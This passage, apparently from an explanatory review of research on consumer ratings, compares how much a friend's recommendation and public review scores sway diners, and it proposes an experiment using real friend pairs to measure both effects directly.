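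The friends differed just as much: they were anonymous numbers in the hotel surveys, contacts on a website in the four field studies and imagined people in the ticket study. None of the researchers observed a close friend giving her opinion in person, with her reasons and a record of earlier tips. The experiments on advice suggest that such a friend would have more influence, because judges respond to an adviser's record and to good arguments. But she is only one person, and a large gap between two public scores might still affect a diner's decision more.

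To answer the question directly, researchers could have pairs of real friends eat the same meal separately and rate it. Before one friend entered a rating, the researchers would show them a public average and the other's rating, each raised or lowered at random. The changes in the diners' ratings would then give c and f for the same people, the same meal and the same scale. None of the studies in the table did this. The best supported comparison so far is that, in an imagined choice, a difference of a whole star between public scores outweighs one friend's recommendation, but a difference of a tenth or two does not.
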